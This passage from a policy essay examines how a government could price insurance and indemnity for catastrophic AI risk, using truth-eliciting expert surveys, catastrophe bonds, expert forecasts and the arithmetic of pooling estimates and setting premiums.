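Trout would return much of the fee income to the industry as matching grants for safety research, which each developer would prefer others to fund. Under his quadratic financing formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing.

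The scheme could never pay a claim for human extinction, because even the government could not compensate anyone. Trout accepts that the fee can be seen as a Pigouvian tax.

### Rewarding honest answers

Forecasters normally earn points when events prove them right, but an agency cannot wait for a catastrophe before paying its experts. The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, scores each answer against other people's answers instead. Respondents choose from a list, such as "high risk" or "low risk", and predict what share of the others will choose each option. The main part of the score is

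information score = ln(share who gave the answer ÷ share predicted to give it)

The predicted share is the geometric average of everyone's predictions. An answer scores above zero if it is more common than people predicted. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. It is the sum, over all options, of the actual share times ln(the respondent's predicted share ÷ the actual share). This sum is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

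An invented example shows why experts benefit from answering honestly. Suppose AI systems are either dangerous or safe, and every expert initially thinks the two are equally likely. If the systems are dangerous, 40% of experts will see worrying evidence. If they are safe, 10% will. An expert who has seen such evidence raises their estimate of the chance of danger to 80% and expects 34% of experts to be worried (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%). An expert who has not seen any lowers their estimate to 40% and expects 22% to be worried.

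If the systems are dangerous and everyone answers honestly, 40% say "high risk", but the experts predict only 26% on average. A "high risk" answer then scores ln(40 ÷ 26), or 0.42. If the systems are safe, the same answer scores −0.83. The table shows each expert's expected score.

| Expert | Expected score for "high risk" | Expected score for "low risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Has seen worrying evidence | 0.17 | −0.12 |
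| Has not seen any | −0.33 | 0.02 |

Both do better by telling the truth, because each treats their own evidence as a clue to what others have found. This only works if each expert expects most of the others to be honest. The example also assumes that experts start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have seen since, whereas AI experts often disagree about what the same evidence means. Because the rule rewards honesty rather than accuracy, the agency will pay experts for their sincere opinions even if the whole profession has misjudged the risk.

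Developers have a financial reason to understate the risk. Suppose the agency sets the fee for a $100 billion indemnity from the plain average of 100 experts' estimates. A developer that believes the annual risk is 1% but reports 0.01% lowers the fee by $9.9 million, so the reward for honesty would have to be larger than that. Trout suggests either raising the reward dramatically or ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. The second option is much cheaper, but each developer's answers would then affect only its rivals' fees. Trout thinks this would discourage developers from agreeing with each other to understate the risk, but it might also tempt them to exaggerate it.

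As further protection, he would make sure most respondents were independent experts, fine those who colluded, and reward whistleblowers. He would also bar participants from polling experts shortly before the official survey, because respondents could then base their predictions on the poll instead of their own evidence. He cites a study whose results agree with the theory but says the method needs more testing. He does not specify how the agency should average the answers.

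### Bonds, backstops and invented disasters

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes letting investors set the price instead. Developers would sponsor catastrophe bonds, and an independent index of each developer's safety practices would raise or lower its payments. The bond would pay out after a court judgment, a measurable event such as an AI gaining unauthorised resources, or a set amount of losses across the industry.

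The proposal assumes an annual expected loss of 2% of the investors' money and adds four to six times that amount, for a yearly payment of 10% to 14%. The multiples are at the high end because they include an ambiguity load for the very uncertain probability. If the multiple meant the whole payment divided by expected loss, as it did for the hurricane bonds, the payment would be 8% to 12%. At 10% to 14%, five developers paying $10 million each a year could support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. Investors might also want extra compensation because an AI disaster would probably make AI shares fall at the same time.

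That amount is at most 0.5% of a $100 billion loss, so a public layer could cover some of the rest. GovAI proposes three layers modelled on nuclear liability, with insurers paying first, then the AI industry, then the government. If the government committed in advance, it could demand premiums, security measures and disclosure in return. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation could leave the public with the losses while developers keep the profits, and that developers might take more risks as a result. A fee based on risk would partly address this, provided the government can estimate the risk.

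Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a way to estimate how large AI losses could be. Each year the US Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from a fictional terrorist attack. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. The instructions specify the exact location of the crash and how long the cloud service takes to recover. Insurers calculate the total loss and how much of it they, other insurers and the government would pay.

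All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of those eligible respond. One scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced losses of more than $240 billion. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run, so Carpenter and colleagues think a similar exercise for AI would be worth trying. They acknowledge that an AI disaster could spread much further than a single attack and set off other disasters.

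The exercise would give Trout's agency the size of a loss but not its probability. The Treasury would also have to word the question carefully. Insurers are excluding AI from their standard policies, so an insurer asked only about its own claims might truthfully report that a huge AI disaster would cost it very little.

### How far the estimates differ

The largest recent survey is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026. AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and 10% responded. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that they answered in December 2024, well before the AI agent incidents of 2026, and that researchers at the leading companies were probably under-represented. For the main question, respondents estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction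 or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this wording from the previous round. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 26% of respondents put the chance at 25% or more.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the survey of May and June 2026. One question concerned an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and another an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The overall medians for the larger catastrophe come from a Bloomberg article reprinted in Greek by Insider.gr.

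In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute also asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for an annual probability, which is more useful for a premium. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports their estimates of the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people, with or without AI involvement. The median was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% when they assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

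| Respondents | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,580 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No time limit | 10% |
| AI experts, 2026 panel | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 panel | The same | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.1% / 0.88% / 2.4% |
| AI experts, 2026 panel | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | By 2050 | 62% |
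| Superforecasters, 2026 panel | The same | By 2050 | 70% |
| 46 biology and biosecurity experts | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | 0.3% |

Medians hide much of the disagreement. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters a similar question about 2028 that also included outbreaks causing $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters answered 0.005% or less and a quarter answered 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* compared two groups, 22 people in all, chosen because they disagreed. One group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%.

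Definitions account for some of the differences. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, and they gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if current practices continued. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). Yet the median expert in the institute's panel implied only about a 16% chance by 2031 of any AI event that killed 50 people or caused $100 billion of damage. An indemnity would pay for few of the gradual harms that the 272 experts also rated, such as inequality and environmental damage, or of the intangible effects on civilisation that their definition included.

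### From a catastrophe by 2100 to a claim this year

A chance P of a catastrophe within T years can be turned into an annual chance if the risk is the same every year:

annual chance = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

With P at 5% and 74 years left until the end of 2100, this gives 0.07% a year. The 20% and 0.12% estimates become roughly 0.3% and 0.0016%. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10% (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, Los Angeles Times, 2026), which is just over 1% a year. The 10% median in the AI Impacts survey can't be converted this way because the question had no deadline. It would mean 0.1% a year if the danger were spread over a century and 0.5% if over 20 years.

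The institute's panel gave probabilities for several dates, so its forecasts also show whether the annual risk changes. The rates in the table are based on about four and a half years remaining until the end of 2030.

| Annual chance of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | To 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| Experts | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.06% |
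| Experts, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Experts, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

Experts estimate that the risk until 2030 is about 12 times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. A government that updated its fee every year could respond to the progress it observed instead of averaging over both cases in advance.

However, none of these probabilities is the chance of a claim. A catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would leave few courts able to award damages, and $100 billion would come to about $120 for each person killed. The smaller event is closer to what an indemnity would cover. Its 62% chance by 2050 works out to about 3.9% a year, but that includes accidents that kill 50 people and cost far less than $100 billion.

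To get from there to the chance of a claim, the government also has to estimate how often such an event would cause enough damage to use up the indemnity, how often investigators could trace it to a covered developer, and how often that developer would be legally liable for a loss the indemnity covers. All the percentages below except the 3.9% are invented.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
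| Annual chance of the event | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Damage large enough | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Traced to a covered developer | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Developer liable and loss covered | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Annual chance of a claim | 0.0016% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

The highest result is 320 times the lowest, although all three start from the same forecast. Asking experts directly about the chance of a claim would make the assumptions explicit. It would also require lawyers on the panel, since AI researchers have no special knowledge of whether a court would hold a developer liable.

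Tracing the cause could be particularly hard for an epidemic. If AI raises the annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5%, about four in five such epidemics would not have happened without it. But if nobody can tell which ones, victims may be unable to prove that AI caused theirs.

A limit on the indemnity also makes the fee much smaller than the expected harm. In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, more capable AI raises the annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, at an expected cost of about $100 billion a year in lost lives. Even if every additional epidemic led to a successful claim, the expected cost of a $100 billion indemnity would rise by $850 million a year, less than 1% of that expected harm.

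### Pricing a $100 billion layer

The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose the government promises to cover up to $100 billion of losses above developers' own insurance, and that any accident reaching this layer uses all of it. Three experts put the annual chance of a claim at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, and the government gives them equal weight. Their estimates span a factor of 100, half the gap between the upper and lower quartiles of Parry and colleagues' forecasters.

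Arithmetic pooling gives (0.01% + 0.1% + 1%) ÷ 3, or 0.37%, and an expected loss of $370 million a year. Geometric pooling takes the cube root of the product of the three estimates, which gives 0.1% and an expected loss of $100 million a year. If the optimist's estimate falls to 0.001% and the pessimist's rises to 10%, the arithmetic average rises to 3.37% and the expected loss to about $3.4 billion. The geometric average stays at 0.1% because the tenfold fall and the tenfold rise cancel out.

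The arithmetic average can never be lower than the highest estimate divided by the number of experts. Probabilities cannot be negative, so the sum of the estimates is at least as large as the highest one:

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n ≥ highest p ÷ n

With three experts, a single 10% estimate makes the premium at least $3.33 billion, whatever the other two think. With 272 experts, that minimum falls to about $37 million. A government that worries about one extreme opinion can therefore reduce its effect by asking more experts, unless many of them share that opinion.

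Geometric pooling lets one expert pull the price down instead. If the optimist in the first panel answers zero, the premium is zero. If a developer on the panel answers one in a trillion instead of 0.01%, the premium falls from $100 million to about $215,000, while the arithmetic premium falls only from $370 million to about $367 million. This is another reason to use the arithmetic average when the survey includes the people paying the fee.

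If each dollar of tax costs the economy another 30 cents, as in the previous section's example, the $370 million fee becomes $481 million. Five developers splitting that equally would each pay about $96 million, nearly ten times what they would pay for the proposed catastrophe bonds. Bond investors who wanted five to seven times the expected loss would charge $1.85 billion to $2.6 billion for the same $100 billion layer.

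### What a private insurer would charge

Suppose an insurer with no other business sells this layer. It must survive a 1-in-200-year loss, pays 10% a year for capital and uses the α rule from the hurricane calculations. If the first or second expert is right, the chance of a claim is below 0.5%, so the 1-in-200 loss is zero. If the pessimist is right, the chance is 1% and the 1-in-200 loss is the full $100 billion. With α at 0.5, the insurer holds capital halfway between the two, or $50 billion, which costs $5 billion a year. Adding the expected loss of $370 million gives a premium of about $5.4 billion.

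An insurer that first blends the experts' probabilities gets a probability of 0.37%. This is below 0.5%, so the rule requires no capital and the premium is $370 million. The difference of $5 billion is an ambiguity load, more than 13 times the expected loss. A government does not have to hold this capital, so it has no reason to charge this load.

| | Experts at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% | Experts at 0.001%, 0.1%, 10% |
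|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $0.37 billion | $3.37 billion |
| Capital, blending first | $0 | $100 billion |
| Premium, blending first | $0.37 billion | $13.37 billion |
| Capital, α = 0.5 | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Premium, α = 0.5 | $5.37 billion | $8.37 billion |
| Premium, α = 1 | $10.37 billion | $13.37 billion |

With the wider spread, the blended probability is 3.37%, which is above 0.5%, so blending requires the full $100 billion of capital. At α = 0.5 the insurer still holds $50 billion, because the two lower estimates still imply a 1-in-200 loss of zero. It therefore charges $5 billion less than it would for a known risk of 3.37%. This makes its ambiguity load negative, although the same α produced a load of $5 billion when the disagreement was moderate.

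These jumps happen because the layer pays everything or nothing, so under the rule, the capital required depends only on whether the chance of a claim is above 0.5%. If the pessimist in the first panel said 0.49% instead of 1%, the insurer would need no capital and would charge $200 million. At 0.51%, it would need $50 billion of capital and would charge $5.2 billion, 26 times as much, for almost the same risk. No survey could measure a probability this small precisely enough to show whether it is above 0.5%.

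If a claim were equally likely to be any amount up to $100 billion, the jump would disappear. If the pessimist put the probability of a claim at 0.51%, their 1-in-200 loss would be only about $2 billion, and the premium would be about $200 million. At 1%, the 1-in-200 loss would be $50 billion. The insurer would then hold $25 billion at α = 0.5 and charge about $2.7 billion, half the price of the layer that pays all or nothing.

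An insurer could instead hold capital equal to the average loss in the worst 0.5% of years. At the blended probability of 0.37%, 74% of those years would bring a $100 billion claim, so the insurer would hold $74 billion and charge about $7.8 billion. The blended price of $370 million is low partly because the 1-in-200 rule excludes any loss rarer than that, however large. An insurer with $370 million of premium and no capital could pay less than 1% of a claim.

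### Weighting experts by track record

The premium in the first panel depends mostly on the pessimist's weight, though equal weights may seem unfair to experts who have forecast well. If the government reduces the pessimist's weight from a third to 10% and divides the rest equally, the expected loss falls from $370 million to about $150 million. To reach the geometric figure of $100 million, the government would have to give the pessimist less than 5%.

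Under the updating rule used for reactors, it would take more than 200 years without an accident to reduce the pessimist's weight from a third to 5%. A useful track record therefore has to come from forecasts of other, more frequent events.

Parry and colleagues compare forecasts with the results of a trial that gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025 and the internet, and the others only the internet. The median forecaster expected 27% of those with AI to complete the three main tasks, and 12% of those without. In the trial, 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without completed them.

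The most accurate fifth of the forecasters gave a median annual outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. Relying on them alone would reduce the median by 40%, but the middle half of their estimates still spanned a 72-fold range, from 0.01% to 0.725%.

Judging experts on a different question could have favoured the pessimists. In the 2025 study, most participants thought AI would not match top virologists at solving laboratory problems until after 2030. The institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025. Forecasters had underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. Experts who did well on one of these questions might have done badly on the other, so a government could change the fee substantially by choosing which question to judge them on.

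The forecasters in the trial study still gave a median risk of 0.3% after o3 had passed the virology test, although the earlier experts had said that such a result would raise the risk to 1.5%. The groups and questions were not identical, so neither median is necessarily wrong. But a government using the experts' 1.5% would charge five times as much as one using the forecasters' 0.3%.

### Trimming the extremes

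Statisticians often drop the highest and lowest answers in a survey before averaging the rest. With three experts, only the middle estimate of 0.1% remains, so the premium is $100 million for both the narrow and the wide spread. Although this removes one expert from each end, dropping the optimist hardly affects the arithmetic average, while dropping the pessimist removes 90% of the first panel's expected loss and 99% of the second's.

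The bias remains in a larger panel. Suppose 95 of 100 experts say 0.1% and five say 5%. The average is 0.345%, for a premium of $345 million. If the government drops the five highest and five lowest answers, the premium is $100 million. Using the published median has the same effect. The mean among Parry and colleagues' forecasters must have been at least 0.33%, even if everyone gave the lowest answer consistent with the reported quarters. It was higher if some gave answers well above 1%.

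Some extreme answers are mistakes. In a panel of 100, an expert who means 0.1% but types 10% adds $99 million to the premium. The government can correct this by asking the expert to confirm the figure. It could also ask the experts with the highest and lowest estimates to explain their reasoning, then let everyone revise. The outbreak risk estimates from Parry and colleagues' respondents moved much closer together after they had seen the novice trial's results and one another's forecasts. Some may have learned from the evidence and others may have followed the group, but the survey results can't distinguish the two. The government should therefore keep the original, independent answers as well as the revised ones.

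### A refundable premium

The government could avoid choosing between the experts by charging what the pessimist thinks is fair and promising to return the excess. In the first panel, developers would pay $1 billion a year. The government would keep $370 million as the expected loss and hold the other $630 million as a deposit, which it would refund after ten years without a claim. Refunds like those from the nuclear pools would also return most of the expected loss.

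The cost to developers depends on whether the government pays interest on their deposit. The nuclear pools did not pay interest. With a 5% interest rate and a 3.5% chance that a claim occurs and developers lose the deposit, the total cost is about $627 million if the government pays no interest. If it does pay interest, the cost falls to about $392 million, only $22 million more than the expected loss.

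Ten years of deposits would cover only about 6% of a single claim, so they might be more useful as an incentive than as a fund. If only the developer responsible for an accident lost its deposit, each developer would have a reason to prevent its own accidents. A fee shared equally across the industry does not provide that incentive.
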